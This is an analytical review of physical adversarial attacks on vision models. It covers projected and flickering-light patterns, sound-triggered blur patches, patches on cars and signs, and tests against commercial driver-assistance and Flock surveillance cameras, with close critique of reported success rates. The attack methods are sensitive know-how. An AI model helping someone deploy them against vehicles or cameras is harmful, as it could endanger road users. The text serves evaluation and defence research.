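Both of those experiments attacked detectors. In *Do Adaptive Active Attacks Pose Greater Risk Than Static Attacks?*, Drenkow, Lennon and colleagues compared static and adaptive attacks on a classifier, ResNet-50, with white-box access. They simulated a camera approaching a patch from 20 metres away to 2 metres. The static attack used one patch for the whole approach, while the adaptive attacks divided it into 4, 8 or 12 intervals and used a different patch in each.

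Averaged over all distances and then over 15 target classes, the success rate rose from 0.40 with one patch to 0.51 with twelve. When every background was a picture of a street sign that changed size with the distance, the mean rose from 0.56 to 0.63.

The gain was uneven. In the street-sign test, patches for "basketball" improved from 0.78 to 0.90 with twelve intervals, while patches for "mop" fell from 0.83 to 0.66. In some intervals the success rate was much lower than in the intervals on either side. Drenkow and colleagues think these drops occurred because they computed each patch separately and some searches got stuck on a poor pattern.

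Switching also gives the defender something to notice. If a system detects each switch with probability d, the chance that an attack with N patches succeeds without being noticed is

```
success rate × (1 − d)^(N − 1)
```

A single patch never switches, so the second factor is 1. Suppose d is only 5%. The mean success rates from the first experiment then become:

| Patches | Success rate | Success without detection |
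|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| 8 | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| 12 | 0.51 | 0.29 |

With twelve patches, a detection rate of about 2% per switch is enough to cancel the gain. The formula assumes that every switch is equally easy to notice, but changing light and moving people on a busy street could hide many of them. The experiment also left out changes in lighting, and the simulated patch always faced the camera squarely.

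A patch could also adapt to the camera's position without using a screen or changing over time. Drenkow and colleagues mention displays that look different from different positions, and mosaics of several static patches.

### Projected patterns and phantom images

In *SLAP* (short-lived adversarial perturbations), Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues (2020) used a projector to shine a computed pattern onto a stop sign. A sticker affects every passing car until somebody removes it, but an attacker can turn a projection on for one car and then off again without touching the sign. The pattern can stay the same while the light is on, so the main advantage of changing the sign over time is control over which cars see the pattern.

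Projected light can only add to the light already on the surface, and the surface reflects some colours much better than others. Suppose a red sign reflects 80% of red light and 10% of green and blue light. If the ambient light has a strength of 100 in each colour, and the projector adds 100 of green, the camera receives

```
                            red   green   blue
ambient light only           80     10     10
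with green projection        80     20     10
```

Suppose a projector raises the green light coming from a red sign from 10 to 20, a change of 100%. If the ambient light is ten times as strong, the same projection raises green only from 100 to 110, a change of 10%. According to Lovisotto and colleagues, an office projector might light a square metre with about 2,000 lux, while a sunny day provides about 18,000.

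The researchers therefore had to learn which colours they could achieve. They projected a series of plain colours onto the sign, recorded the results with a camera, and trained a small network to predict the recorded colour from any combination of surface and projected colour. The attack then computed its gradient through this network, as earlier attacks had done through simulated changes of angle or brightness.

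They tested two detectors, YOLOv3 and Mask-RCNN, and the two traffic-sign classifiers that Eykholt's group had used for its stickers. In tests without bright light, the attack caused errors over a variety of distances and angles, in up to 99% of cases under the best conditions. Guesmi and colleagues give a success rate of over 77% against the two detectors in tests from a moving vehicle on a private road.

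A projected picture can also fool a driver-assistance system without any computed pattern. *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020) describes "phantoms", flat images that the system treats as real objects. In one experiment, researchers hid a road sign in an advertisement on a digital billboard, and a Tesla on Autopilot stopped in the middle of the road. In another, they projected a picture of a pedestrian onto the road, and the car braked. A second commercial system, the Mobileye 630, issued false warnings.

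These systems correctly recognised the picture of a stop sign but treated it as a physical object, so a classifier with perfect accuracy on stop signs could still contribute to this error. The billboard showed the sign for less than half a second, according to Ben-Gurion University's *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*. A human driver could easily miss it.

### Stripes from a rolling shutter

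Many cameras, including most phone cameras, have a rolling shutter, which exposes the rows of an image one after another. If a lamp flickers during the exposure, different rows receive different amounts of light and the picture has horizontal stripes, even when the flicker is too fast for a person to see. Engineers had already used these stripes to send data from lamps to cameras.

Sayles, Hooda and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Perturbations*, used it to attack a classifier. They describe the picture as

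```
picture = ambient picture + lamp picture × g(row)
```

The ambient picture is what the camera would record with the attacker's lamp off, and the lamp picture is the extra light it would record with the lamp fully on. The factor g is the lamp's average brightness while the camera exposes that row, between 0 and 1. Suppose the lamp is on for two time steps and off for two, and each row starts its exposure one step after the row above. The values of g are then

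```
row                        1     2     3     4     5     6     7     8

exposure of one step       1     1     0     0     1     1     0     0
exposure of two steps      1    0.5    0    0.5    1    0.5    0    0.5
exposure of four steps    0.5   0.5   0.5   0.5   0.5   0.5   0.5   0.5
```

The stripes disappear at the longest exposure, and Sayles's team accordingly found that the attack worked best with short exposures. Cameras usually use short exposures in bright scenes, but the lamp's light is also weaker there relative to the ambient light.

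A lamp with red, green and blue LEDs makes coloured stripes in the image, and the attack computes a sequence of colours that raises the probability of a target class. The attacker doesn't know when the camera will start capturing an image, so the stripes may begin at any row. The computation therefore averages over all possible starting rows, as well as viewing angles and errors in colour.

The researchers lit real objects with such a lamp and classified the photographs with ResNet-101. The network labelled a coffee mug correctly with 55% confidence without the attack signal, but labelled it "perfume" with 70% confidence under the flickering light. Across various conditions, the target label appeared in 84% of photographs of this mug, the highest rate they reported for any object.

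This attack turns changes in light over time into stripes in a single image, so a classifier can be vulnerable without processing video. The attacker can turn the effect off or change the target label by changing the light signal. But the attack can only produce translucent stripes, and a camera that exposes all its rows at once would not record them.

*Imperceptible CMOS camera dazzle for adversarial attacks on deep neural networks* (2023) describes a variant in which the pulsing light shines directly into the camera, and shows how bright the light can be before people notice it. The attacker doesn't have to light the object, but the beam has to cover the camera's aperture, which is presumably harder when the camera moves.

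### A patch that needs a trigger

A printed patch's effect can also switch on and off when something else changes the image. In *TPatch*, Zhu, Ji and colleagues (2023) designed a patch that is harmless in a sharp picture and causes an error in a blurred one. They produced the blur with sound. Many cameras use motion sensors to keep the picture steady, and sound at a suitable pitch makes these sensors report movement that isn't happening. The camera tries to compensate for this movement, which blurs the picture.

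To compute the patch for a classifier, they combined two losses:

```
−log P(target | blurred picture)  −  λ × log( 1 − P(target | sharp picture) )
```

The first part of the loss is small when the blurred picture gets the target label, and the second is small when the sharp picture doesn't. With λ = 1, an ordinary patch that gives the target a probability of 0.9 in both pictures has a loss of 0.11 + 2.30 = 2.41. A patch that gives it 0.9 in the blurred picture and 0.05 in the sharp one has a loss of 0.11 + 0.05 = 0.16, so minimising the loss favours this patch.

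The classifier tests were digital and used eight networks. An attack counted as successful only if the blurred picture got the target label and the sharp one kept its original label. Overall, 85.7% of attacks succeeded, but success varied widely between targets. On Inception v3, the patch for "traffic light" succeeded more than 99% of the time and the one for "trolleybus" 0.04% of the time. Patches computed on one family of networks worked less well on other networks, with average success rates of 38% and 46%.

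On closed roads, the researchers tested only detectors. They drove a small vehicle towards a patch, usually at 5 km/h, with a phone on the front as its camera. For each video, they found the run of 150 consecutive frames in which the attack worked best. With white-box access, a patch on a stop sign hid the sign from the detector in every frame of these runs, and a patch on a board made the detector report a stop sign that wasn't there in 86.4% of frames. With the sound but no patch, the detector missed the sign in only 3.3% of frames, so blur alone doesn't explain the failures.

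A video had about 300 frames, so an attack that failed in half of them could still score 100%. The researchers also ran the detector on recorded video, and no vehicle acted on its output. Vibration from ordinary driving on three types of road rarely triggered the patch. It did so in 0.2% of frames when the patch was meant to hide a sign and 2.2% when it was meant to create one, again counting the worst run of 150 frames. The sound source worked from inside the car, from a following car, and from the roadside up to about 6 metres away.

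Zhu and colleagues argue that such a patch is harder to find than an ordinary one, because a test car driven past it when the sound is not playing would show nothing wrong.

### Models that read a sequence

All the attacks above cause errors in individual frames. A video classifier takes many frames at once and gives them a single label, such as "swimming" or "applauding". It has to compare frames, since a still picture often doesn't show what someone is doing.

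This comparison can make a very faint change matter. Suppose a network contains a feature that responds to rhythmic movement by adding the brightness of every odd frame and subtracting that of every even frame. A flicker that raises and lowers the brightness by one step out of 255 gives

```
steady scene:     100 − 100 + 100 − 100 + ...  =   0
faint flicker:    101 −  99 + 101 −  99 + ...  =  32   over 32 frames
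```

A classifier that processed each frame separately would receive a change of one step, which is rarely enough to cause an error, while the video classifier's feature rises from 0 to 32. Extra frames help the attacker when the model combines them in a way that makes the changes add up. If a model scored each frame separately and averaged the scores, a small shift in every score would shift the average by the same small amount.

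Pony and colleagues exploited this with their flickering LED lamp, although they could choose only three numbers per frame, one each for red, green and blue. Their paper, *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks* (2020), reports that one flicker pattern can work on many videos and does better than random flicker. The patterns also transferred between models.

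With a real lamp, the attacker can't control when the classifier's sequence begins. In the example above, a delay of one frame would turn 32 into −32. The pattern therefore has to work from any starting point, and the version that did was strong enough for people to see. The authors suggest that being visible may not matter if nobody is watching, or if people take the pattern for ordinary flickering. It still seriously limits the idea of an invisible attack, because the faintest patterns rely on timing that the attacker can't control.

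### From frames to a decision

A success rate per frame doesn't determine what a vehicle or an alarm will do. That depends on how the system combines its frames. Suppose a system acts on a wrong label only after five wrong frames in a row. The abstract stickers made by Eykholt's group produced the target label in 84.8% of sampled frames as a car drove towards a stop sign. If frames were independent, like separate coin tosses, the probability that five given frames all get this label would be

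```
0.848⁵ = 0.44
```

Now suppose instead that a single correct frame in 30 is enough for the system to recognise the sign. A car that remembers every sign it has recognised would come close to this rule. An attack that works in 90% of frames then has to succeed 30 times in a row:

```
0.9³⁰ = 0.04
```

The attack wins only 4% of the time, despite its higher success rate per frame.

Real frames are not independent, because consecutive frames show almost the same object in almost the same light. Shankar and colleagues' best network on ImageNet-Vid labelled 84.8% of the chosen frames correctly with no attack (the match with the sticker result is a coincidence). If errors were independent, it would label 20 frames in a row correctly in about 4% of videos. It actually labelled all of roughly 20 similar frames correctly in 70.2% of videos.

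The road tests by Zhu and colleagues suggest that successful attacks also come in clusters. One patch made the detector Faster R-CNN report a false stop sign in all of the best 50 consecutive frames, but in only 64% of the best 150. If each frame independently had a 64% chance of success, the chance of success in all of 50 given frames would be less than one in a billion. The patch most likely worked well over part of the approach and poorly over the rest.

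To see how such clustering affects the two rules, suppose an attack works in 99% of frames on four out of five drives, and much less often on the fifth. The average is still 84.8% if the rate on the fifth drive is 28%, and 90% if it is 54%. The table also includes the extreme case, in which all frames of a drive give the same result.

| Outcome (average success per frame) | Independent frames | One drive in five is bad | All frames of a drive alike |
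|---|---|---|---|
| Five given frames all wrong (84.8%) | 44% | 76% | 84.8% |
| Five wrong frames in a row somewhere among 20 (84.8%) | 97% | 80% | 84.8% |
| No correct frame among 30 (90%) | 4% | 59% | 90% |

Clustering increases both of the original figures and makes the attack on the stricter system much more dangerous than one would expect from the 4% figure. But clustering doesn't always help the attacker. If the system watches for 20 frames and any run of five wrong ones is enough, independent frames almost guarantee such a run, whereas with clustering the attack fails throughout some drives. Experimenters should therefore report how many whole drives succeeded, because readers can't tell these cases apart from pooled frames from a few drives.

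Waiting for more frames also delays the car's response. At 30 frames a second, five frames take a sixth of a second and 30 take a full second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres. The Tesla in the billboard experiment reacted to a sign that was visible for less than half a second. A system that required frames to agree for a full second would have ignored the sign, but it would also have been slower to brake for a real pedestrian.

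## How well do patches work outside the laboratory?

Patches usually succeed less often as tests move from edited images to printed patches and then to commercial products. A computer can paste a patch into an image at an ideal size and brightness. A printed patch has to work through a moving camera, and a commercial product may combine many frames before it reacts. Few studies follow the same patch through all these stages, so the drop in success has to be inferred from separate experiments, most of them on detectors.

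### Rendering the patch realistically

Many digital tests paste a square patch upright anywhere in a picture, without adjusting the patch's brightness. In *REAP*, Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022) built a stricter digital test from 14,651 road signs in 8,433 street photographs. They worked out how a patch stuck to each sign would look in that photograph.

Their software locates points on the sign's outline and uses them to tilt and stretch the patch to the sign's angle. It then adjusts the brightness:

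```
rendered value  =  α × patch value  +  β
```

Here β is a typical dark value of the sign in the photograph, and α is the difference between that and a typical bright value. Suppose a sign in the shade has a dark value of 0.1 and a bright value of 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. White parts of the patch then become 0.5 and black parts 0.1, so the pattern keeps only 40% of its contrast.

To check the method, the researchers photographed 11 signs in four scenes, with and without a printed patch. Matching the sign's perspective placed the patch's corners about a third more accurately than just shifting and resizing the patch.

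They then tried existing attacks on three research detectors, Faster R-CNN, YOLOF and DINO. The attacks failed on most of the signs, whereas patches succeed almost every time on simpler benchmarks. Success on a synthetic version of the test correlated only weakly with success on the realistic one, so a simple test may not rank attacks correctly. Lighting and the patch's position affected success most, and the viewing angle somewhat less.

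These patches were still digital, and each photograph shows a sign from one position. The benchmark therefore can't measure how long a patch keeps working as a camera approaches.

### One printed patch from many viewpoints

Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, tested how a fixed patch performs as the camera moves. They photographed a real scene from many sides and reconstructed it with Gaussian splatting, which builds a scene from small translucent blobs of colour and adjusts them until the rendered views match the photographs. A computer can then render the scene from new positions. They used an existing attack to compute a patch for one photograph, the anchor view, and attached the patch to the object's surface in the reconstruction.

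They compared these renderings with real photographs of seven objects: three road signs, a laptop, a book, an envelope and a binder. They printed a patch for each object, stuck it on and photographed it from various positions, taking about 305 images per scene. For every photograph, they rendered the same view in AdvScene. They also tried the usual shortcut of warping a flat patch to fit the view and pasting it in. The classifier was a vision transformer, the same model they had used to compute the patches. The table shows how often it gave the target label.

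| Distance | Angle | Printed patch | Flat overlay | AdvScene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.6% | 50.0% | 58.6% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.2% | 57.7% | 31.7% |
| Under 1 m | 45° or more | 0.2% | 59.9% | 0.0% |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.7% | 44.5% | 63.7% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 49.0% | 47.2% | 53.4% |
| 1–3 m | 45° or more | 66.9% | 55.6% | 61.6% |
| 3 m or more | Under 15° | 24.7% | 13.9% | 42.2% |
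| 3 m or more | 15–45° | 20.2% | 8.3% | 34.8% |
| All views | | 45.3% | 51.7% | 46.0% |

Even with white-box access, the printed patches produced the target label in fewer than half of the photographs. The flat overlay was least accurate close up and from the side, where its predicted success rate was 60% but the printed patches almost never worked.

Yuan and Zhang report 99.3% agreement between AdvScene and the photographs. That figure compares only the two overall averages, so overestimates in some rows cancel underestimates in others. The average error over the eight rows is 6.3 percentage points for AdvScene and 19.0 for the flat overlay. At 3 metres or more, the flat overlay was more accurate because AdvScene overestimated success by about 15 to 17 points. Even where the rates match, the patch may have succeeded in different views.

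Steep angles made the attack fail at under a metre but gave the highest success rate of all at 1 to 3 metres. The seven objects may contribute unequally to the table's rows, so the table doesn't cleanly measure the effect of angle.

Yuan and Zhang then rendered 2,457 views of each of 87 other scenes. In the 59 scenes that centred on a single object, they attacked three classifiers and two detectors. Targeted attacks on the classifiers worked best near the anchor view, and their success dropped sharply as the camera moved away. An attack reported only from its anchor view can therefore look far more dangerous than it would be in use.

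For untargeted attacks and attacks that hide an object, they subtracted the failures that occur anyway:

```
attack gain  =  failure rate with the patch  −  failure rate without it
```

If a detector misses a distant sign in 50% of views with the patch and 35% without it, the patch raises the miss rate by 15 percentage points, but many studies would report the 50%.

The other 28 scenes came from cameras on cars, and the goal of the attack was to hide road signs from the detectors YOLOv8 and RT-DETR. The gain disappeared faster than in the single-object scenes, and it was lopsided because a car passes a roadside sign on one side, so the view becomes steeper in only one direction. These results are less certain than those for single objects because the comparison with printed patches used a classifier rather than a detector, and because AdvScene was least accurate from 3 metres or more, the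 distance at which a car's camera records most signs.

The same method shows which design choices matter when the camera moves. Patches computed without simulated changes of view almost never worked away from the anchor view. Simulating changes of angle, size and position helped a lot, while simulating only blur or only camera noise did almost nothing. Penalising unprintable colours also made little difference, but this test could hardly have shown a benefit, because a rendered patch is never printed.

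### Cars seen from the air

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, compared a patch on a car's roof with strips laid on the ground around the car. With white-box access, they attacked a YOLOv3 detector they had adapted to aerial pictures. They mainly measured how much a patch lowered the detector's objectness score, its confidence that a box contains an object.

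Woo and Lee's table of physical results cites *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* by Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) and repeats all eleven of its measurements. The numbers of video frames also add up to the same totals. Woo and Lee's 2026 paper therefore contains new digital results but no new physical ones, and the printed patches were probably different from the ones they computed.

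Du and colleagues filmed a side street from a tenth floor, about 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres. They printed the roof patch at 119 by 84 centimetres and made each strip 3.2 metres long. The table gives the average reduction in score for the side street.

| Test | Patch on the roof | Strips around the car |
|---|---|---|
| Digital, Woo and Lee | 73% | 86% |
| Digital, Du and colleagues | 71% | 81% |
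| Printed, Du and colleagues | 66–80% | 25% and 57% |

The strips did better than the roof patch in edited images but worse in the street. Woo and Lee suggest that the strips depend on exact placement relative to the car, whereas a roof patch moves with it. This is plausible, but the strips were physically tested only once on each of two cars, both parked in sunlight.

The ranking in edited images also depends on the measure. Woo and Lee report a mean average precision of 56.2 without a patch, 6.0 with the roof patch and 7.5 with the strips, so by this measure the roof patch was already slightly stronger. The choice of measure also affects their conclusion that simulating rain, fog and snow while computing the patch doesn't help. In all six of their comparisons, patches computed with simulated weather reduced the objectness score less but lowered the detector's precision more.

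A patch can lower a car's detection score without hiding the car. Suppose the detector reports an object when the score is at least 0.5, and gives an unpatched car 0.95. The weakest result in the car park left 74.6% of the original score, which would be 0.71 here, so the detector would still report the car. The roof patch on the grey car in the street reduced the score to 25% of the original, which would be 0.24 here and would hide the car.

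A random pattern on a roof can also confuse a detector. In Woo and Lee's digital test, it lowered precision from 56.2 to 20.0, about 72% of the loss that the computed patch caused. Du and colleagues compared printed patches only with bare cars, not with printed random patterns, so their street results don't separate the effect of the computed design from the effect of a large sheet of paper.

### Patches for unfamiliar detectors

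An attacker without access to the target model needs a patch that transfers from other models. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make patches transfer by attacking several stages of a detector at once. Their patch lowers the detector's confidence that it has found a person, shifts the bounding boxes, and disrupts the step that removes duplicate boxes.

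They tested eight detectors on two photo collections and measured mean average precision. They compared each detector's output with its own output on the unpatched picture, not with the people who were really there, so every detector scores 100% before the attack. If a detector finds only 80 of 100 people in the unpatched pictures, the 20 it misses are not counted.

In their comparison with five earlier methods, the new patch reduced precision to 6.2% for YOLOv5 and 28.4% for Faster R-CNN on the INRIA collection of pedestrian photographs. Each patch was computed on the detector it attacked, so these results don't test transfer. When the researchers moved patches between YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, precision was 10.2% in one direction and 32.2% in the other. It is unclear which direction is which, because the text and the table's headings are inconsistent about which detectors are the targets.

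The disagreement affects how to read the most striking numbers, those in the YOLOv2 column for INRIA, which are all below 1.2%. If the columns show where the patches came from, according to the heading, then patches computed on YOLOv2 defeat every detector. If they show the targets, according to the text, then almost any patch defeats YOLOv2, which would be much weaker evidence of how well the patches transfer. The second reading seems more likely, since YOLOv2 is the oldest YOLO model in the test.

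In the physical test, volunteers wore a printed patch of 24 by 24 centimetres 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres from the camera, facing it or turned 30 degrees to either side. The researchers ran 20 trials in each of the nine positions and counted how often the detector missed the person. They describe 1.5 metres as far range, but many surveillance cameras film from much further away. At 10 metres, this patch would look as small as a 3.6-centimetre patch does at 1.5 metres. Twenty trials per position also leave a wide margin of error. With 18 successes, the true rate could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%.

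Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, computed a patch on the detectors YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN together, adjusting the influence of each during the computation. They tested it digitally on those two and on a third detector, SSD. Only the SSD results measure transfer to another model, because SSD was not used to compute the patch.

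| Patch | SSD on MS-COCO | SSD on PASCAL VOC |
|---|---|---|
| Plain grey | 56.9% | 49.3% |
| Plain white | 52.1% | 43.8% |
| Best earlier attack | 37.5% | 28.8% |
| New attack | 32.1% | 26.3% |

The figures are mean average precision, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. The plain patches control for the effect of covering part of an object. The new patch is clearly stronger than they are, but it beats the best earlier attack by only 5.4 points on one photo collection and 2.5 on the other. On PASCAL VOC with YOLOv5, the earlier attack did slightly better, although Zhu and colleagues claim that their patch is consistently stronger.

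They also claim high success rates in real scenes. Their evidence is photographs of cars and people with and without printed patches, plus pictures from a driving simulator. Photographs like these show that the patch can work. To establish a success rate, the researchers would need to count every attempt, including the failures, and choose viewpoints by a rule they had set before seeing the results.

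### Traffic signs and commercial cars

A commercial car is harder to attack than a detector on a laptop because the attacker doesn't know the car's model or how the car uses the model's output. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that signs altered without access to the model consistently fooled one commercial car's sign recognition in real driving. Because this result comes from a single car, it doesn't show how widespread the weakness is.

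In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four car models from 2023 and 2024. Two recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limit signs, making five combinations of car and sign. The researchers tried three published attacks meant to hide a sign from a detector, including the method Eykholt's group had used for its stickers. They had to rebuild all three because nobody had published the code. They computed each attack on two detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, which gave 30 tests.

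The researchers drove towards each sign three times, at 5 miles per hour, on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. An attack succeeded if the car's display failed to show the sign when the driver needed it, which was before passing a stop sign or while passing a speed limit sign. Without stickers, every car displayed its signs every time.

In 28 of the 30 tests, the attack failed on all three runs. In the other two, it succeeded on all three by hiding a stop sign from the same car. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers when the attacks were tried on unfamiliar research models. The original rates were a poor guide to which attacks would work on a given car. Eykholt's method had the lowest reported rate, 18.9%, yet one version of it worked every time on the vulnerable car. The attack with the highest reported rate, 89.8%, failed on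 all four cars, although its inventors had reported success against a commercial vehicle.

Wang and colleagues report the failures as fully as the successes, which makes this study unusually informative. Still, three failures in three runs only rule out success rates above about 63%, at 95% confidence. They also overstate their coverage when they claim that the results apply to at least 33.2% of American sign-recognition systems sold in 2023. They count every car sold by five brands, but they drove one model from each of four brands.

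The slow speed probably helped the cars. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 miles per hour and less than 4 seconds at 30, so the cars had several times as long to recognise each sign as they would have on a road.

### Cars that remember a sign

Wang and colleagues also found that some cars keep signs in memory. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, then drove the car past the spot where it had been. Three of the four cars still behaved as if the sign were there. Ordinary object tracking, which follows an object from frame to frame, typically drops a hidden object within three seconds.

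With such a memory, an attack that hides a sign has to succeed during every moment in which the car could recognise it. An attack that makes a false sign appear has to succeed only once. Suppose the approach contains m such moments and the attack succeeds in each with probability x, independently of the others. Then

```
hiding a sign:          x^m
making one appear:      1 − (1 − x)^m

with x = 0.5 and m = 5:     3%  and  97%
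```

The researchers applied this reasoning to printed attacks they had filmed outdoors. They divided the last 30 metres before a stop sign into sections, measured the success rate in each, and averaged the result over several driving speeds and memory times. In the table, the attacker has white-box access to a research detector.

| Hiding attack | Average success per frame | Estimated success against a car with sign memory |
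|---|---|---|
| Eykholt's method | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB (2019) | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE (2022) | 47.5% | 5.2% |

Eykholt's method hid the sign in almost every frame beyond 20 metres, but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. A car that remembers what it has detected would most likely recognise the sign at the last moment. The same memory helps attacks that make a stop sign appear. SIB's version of this attack had an estimated success rate of 87.6% with white-box access and 64.2% on detectors unfamiliar to the attacker.

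These rates are calculated, and two assumptions may make hiding attacks look weaker than they are. Multiplying the rates treats the sections as independent, although successes in consecutive frames tend to cluster. The calculation also counts an attack as failed if the sign is recognised late. A car at 30 miles per hour needs about 13 metres to stop even if it brakes hard at once, so recognising a stop sign from 8 metres away would be too late.

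Wang and colleagues suggest that sign memory may be a major reason for the low success rate on commercial cars. Their results offer only limited support, because the car that failed to display the stop sign had sign memory, while every attack failed on the car without it. Four cars are too few to refute the idea, but differences between the cars' detectors could explain the results just as well.

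### A patterned car at DEF CON

In August 2026, at the DEF CON security conference in Las Vegas, the security specialist Bill Swearingen ran the first public test of noRecognition, a project that generates patterns meant to stop surveillance software from recognising people and vehicles. According to TechSpot, he worked with Donut Media to cover a 2009 Toyota Yaris with one of its patterns. They drove the car past a camera from Flock, whose systems log passing vehicles and their number plates.

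The pattern is meant to fool the detection software. The camera still records, so a person watching the footage would see the car. "We proved it was effective," Swearingen told the news site TechCrunch, and Bitdefender reports that the software logged nothing as the car passed. Bitdefender also says that he ran 31 million tests over the past year while developing the patterns. That number is not a success rate, and we can learn little about Flock's cameras from the tests unless they used Flock's own software.

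Swearingen also has a commercial interest in the result. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* reports that the project has a Kickstarter page showing a possible T-shirt with the pattern.

A missing log entry can have causes other than the pattern, so the camera's ordinary error rate matters. Jalopnik mentions that the town of Roseville, California, found that its Flock cameras read number plates correctly only 29% of the time. Misreading a plate is not the same as logging nothing, and cameras elsewhere may do better. But suppose a camera failed to log 71% of ordinary cars. The chance that it would miss an unpatterned car on every pass would be

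```
 1 pass:      71%
 5 passes:    0.71⁵   =  18%
10 passes:    0.71¹⁰  =   3%
```

If a camera this poor missed the patterned car once, that would mean almost nothing, but a single miss would be much stronger evidence if the camera logged 99% of ordinary cars. A convincing test would send the same car past the same camera many times, with and without the pattern, and publish the camera's logs for every pass. TechSpot reported that Donut Media planned to release a video. Footage could confirm that the car drove past the camera, but the logs are needed to show what the software detected.

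A successful test would also apply only to the version of the software tested. Schneier on Security's *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* (2026) points out that clothing meant to defeat face recognition could stop working after a software update without the wearer knowing.

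## What makes a patch on an object meaningful?

There seems to be no standard definition of a meaningful patch. Wei and colleagues use the word for an ordinary cartoon sticker and describe computed patterns as "meaningless and irregular". They mean meaningful to human viewers, who can tell what the cartoon shows and are less likely to find it suspicious. For a neural network, the computed pattern may be more meaningful. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks* that adversarial patterns work because networks process them as meaningful features and not as noise.

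Other papers judge patches by other standards, often without using the word. Their standards come down to four tests:

1. Does the effect last across views, as the camera's distance and angle change?
2. Would a person still give the object its true label?
3. Would a person take the patch for something ordinary?
4. Is the patch worth using when the attacker could simply cover or remove the object?

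Experiments with printed patches and moving cameras can settle whether a patch still fools a classifier when the view changes. The other criteria depend on people and on the setting, so a patch that counts as meaningful in one place may not in another.

### What the attacker has to preserve

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, asked what limits attackers face in real security problems. They distinguish five kinds of input, listed here from most to least restricted.

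| Kind of input | What the attacker may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable | Change a given input so slightly that nobody can tell | No convincing example found |
| Content-preserving | Change a given input in any way that keeps its content | Illegal stream of a boxing match, altered to evade a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious | Supply anything that looks real to a person | Disguise that gets a banned person past both a camera and guards |
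| Content-constrained | Supply anything that carries a certain kind of content | Spam that still advertises its product |
| Unconstrained | Supply anything at all | Fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

In the boxing example, the viewers are on the attacker's side and will accept a cropped picture or a wide border. The copy doesn't need to look like the original, so it would be wrong to model this attack with a limit on the size of the change.

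Preserving an object's meaning and avoiding suspicion are separate requirements. A garish sticker on a stop sign looks odd, even though the sign is still a stop sign. Replacing the sign with a neat speed-limit sign would look normal, but drivers would no longer stop.

Gilmer and colleagues also tried a content-preserving attack on handwritten digits, changing only background pixels away from the strokes so that people could still read every digit. The classifier had the best defence against faint changes known at the time, but it misclassified every attacked image. Drawing a single line across the image at a random angle also worked, after a median of six queries. Gilmer's group describes the patch made by Brown's group as similar in spirit.

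### How natural do physical attacks look?

Researchers can easily test whether people find a patch ordinary, but many have not. Li and colleagues surveyed 48 papers on physical attacks, and 20 of them claimed that their attack looked natural or stealthy. Eleven of those 20 papers reported no experiment to support the claim, and only five reported asking people.

Li and colleagues then ran a larger study with pictures from a driving simulator. They rendered a car in seven versions: clean, with an ordinary paint design, and with each of five published attacks. Each version appeared in 384 combinations of background, lighting, angle and distance, which made 2,688 pictures. Each of the 126 participants looked at 320 pictures for 2.5 seconds each and rated their naturalness from 1 to 5.

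Clean cars averaged 3.93 for naturalness, and the most natural of the five attacks averaged 2.77. The clean cars may have scored well below 5 because they were computer graphics.

The ratings also depended on viewing conditions. Attacks looked more natural from further away and in brighter light, and changing the conditions could raise naturalness by up to 35%. UPC looked more natural than AdvCam overall, but less natural at some angles and at a distance of 10 metres. A study that shows people one photograph of each attack could therefore rank them wrongly. The picture that an attack imitates had a smaller effect. Three of the attacks disguised their patterns as a bird, a cartoon character or a smile, and using a cat instead raised their naturalness by 5% to 8%.

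For sign classifiers, the best evidence comes from *Adversarial Wear and Tear* by Irshad, Lee and colleagues (2025). They trained a generator on 4,529 pictures of clean and damaged traffic signs, so that a list of numbers controls the cracks, rust, dirt and peeling paint on a sign. Their attack varies these numbers until the classifier's label changes. They showed 32 people ten groups of pictures, each with a real sign and three attacked ones, unlabelled and in random order. The ratings again ran from 1 to 5.

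| Picture | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Real sign | 4.17 |
| Computed wear | 3.66 |
| Laser beam | 2.17 |
| Shadow | 1.66 |

Shadows received the lowest rating, even though people often see them on signs. The pictures contained simulated shadows with simple shapes, so the low rating may not apply to real shadows.

Irshad and colleagues go further than their evidence when they call the computed wear visually indistinguishable from real deterioration. Participants rated the pictures for realism but did not have to pick out the real sign. The statistical test shows that the four kinds of picture differ, but it doesn't compare computed wear with real signs directly.

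The paper also says that such damage emerges passively over time. Real damage does, but weather will not reproduce a pattern that a computer has chosen. In the physical test, the researchers printed a whole speed-limit sign with the damage already on it, but an attacker who can put up a printed sign could put up a different sign instead.

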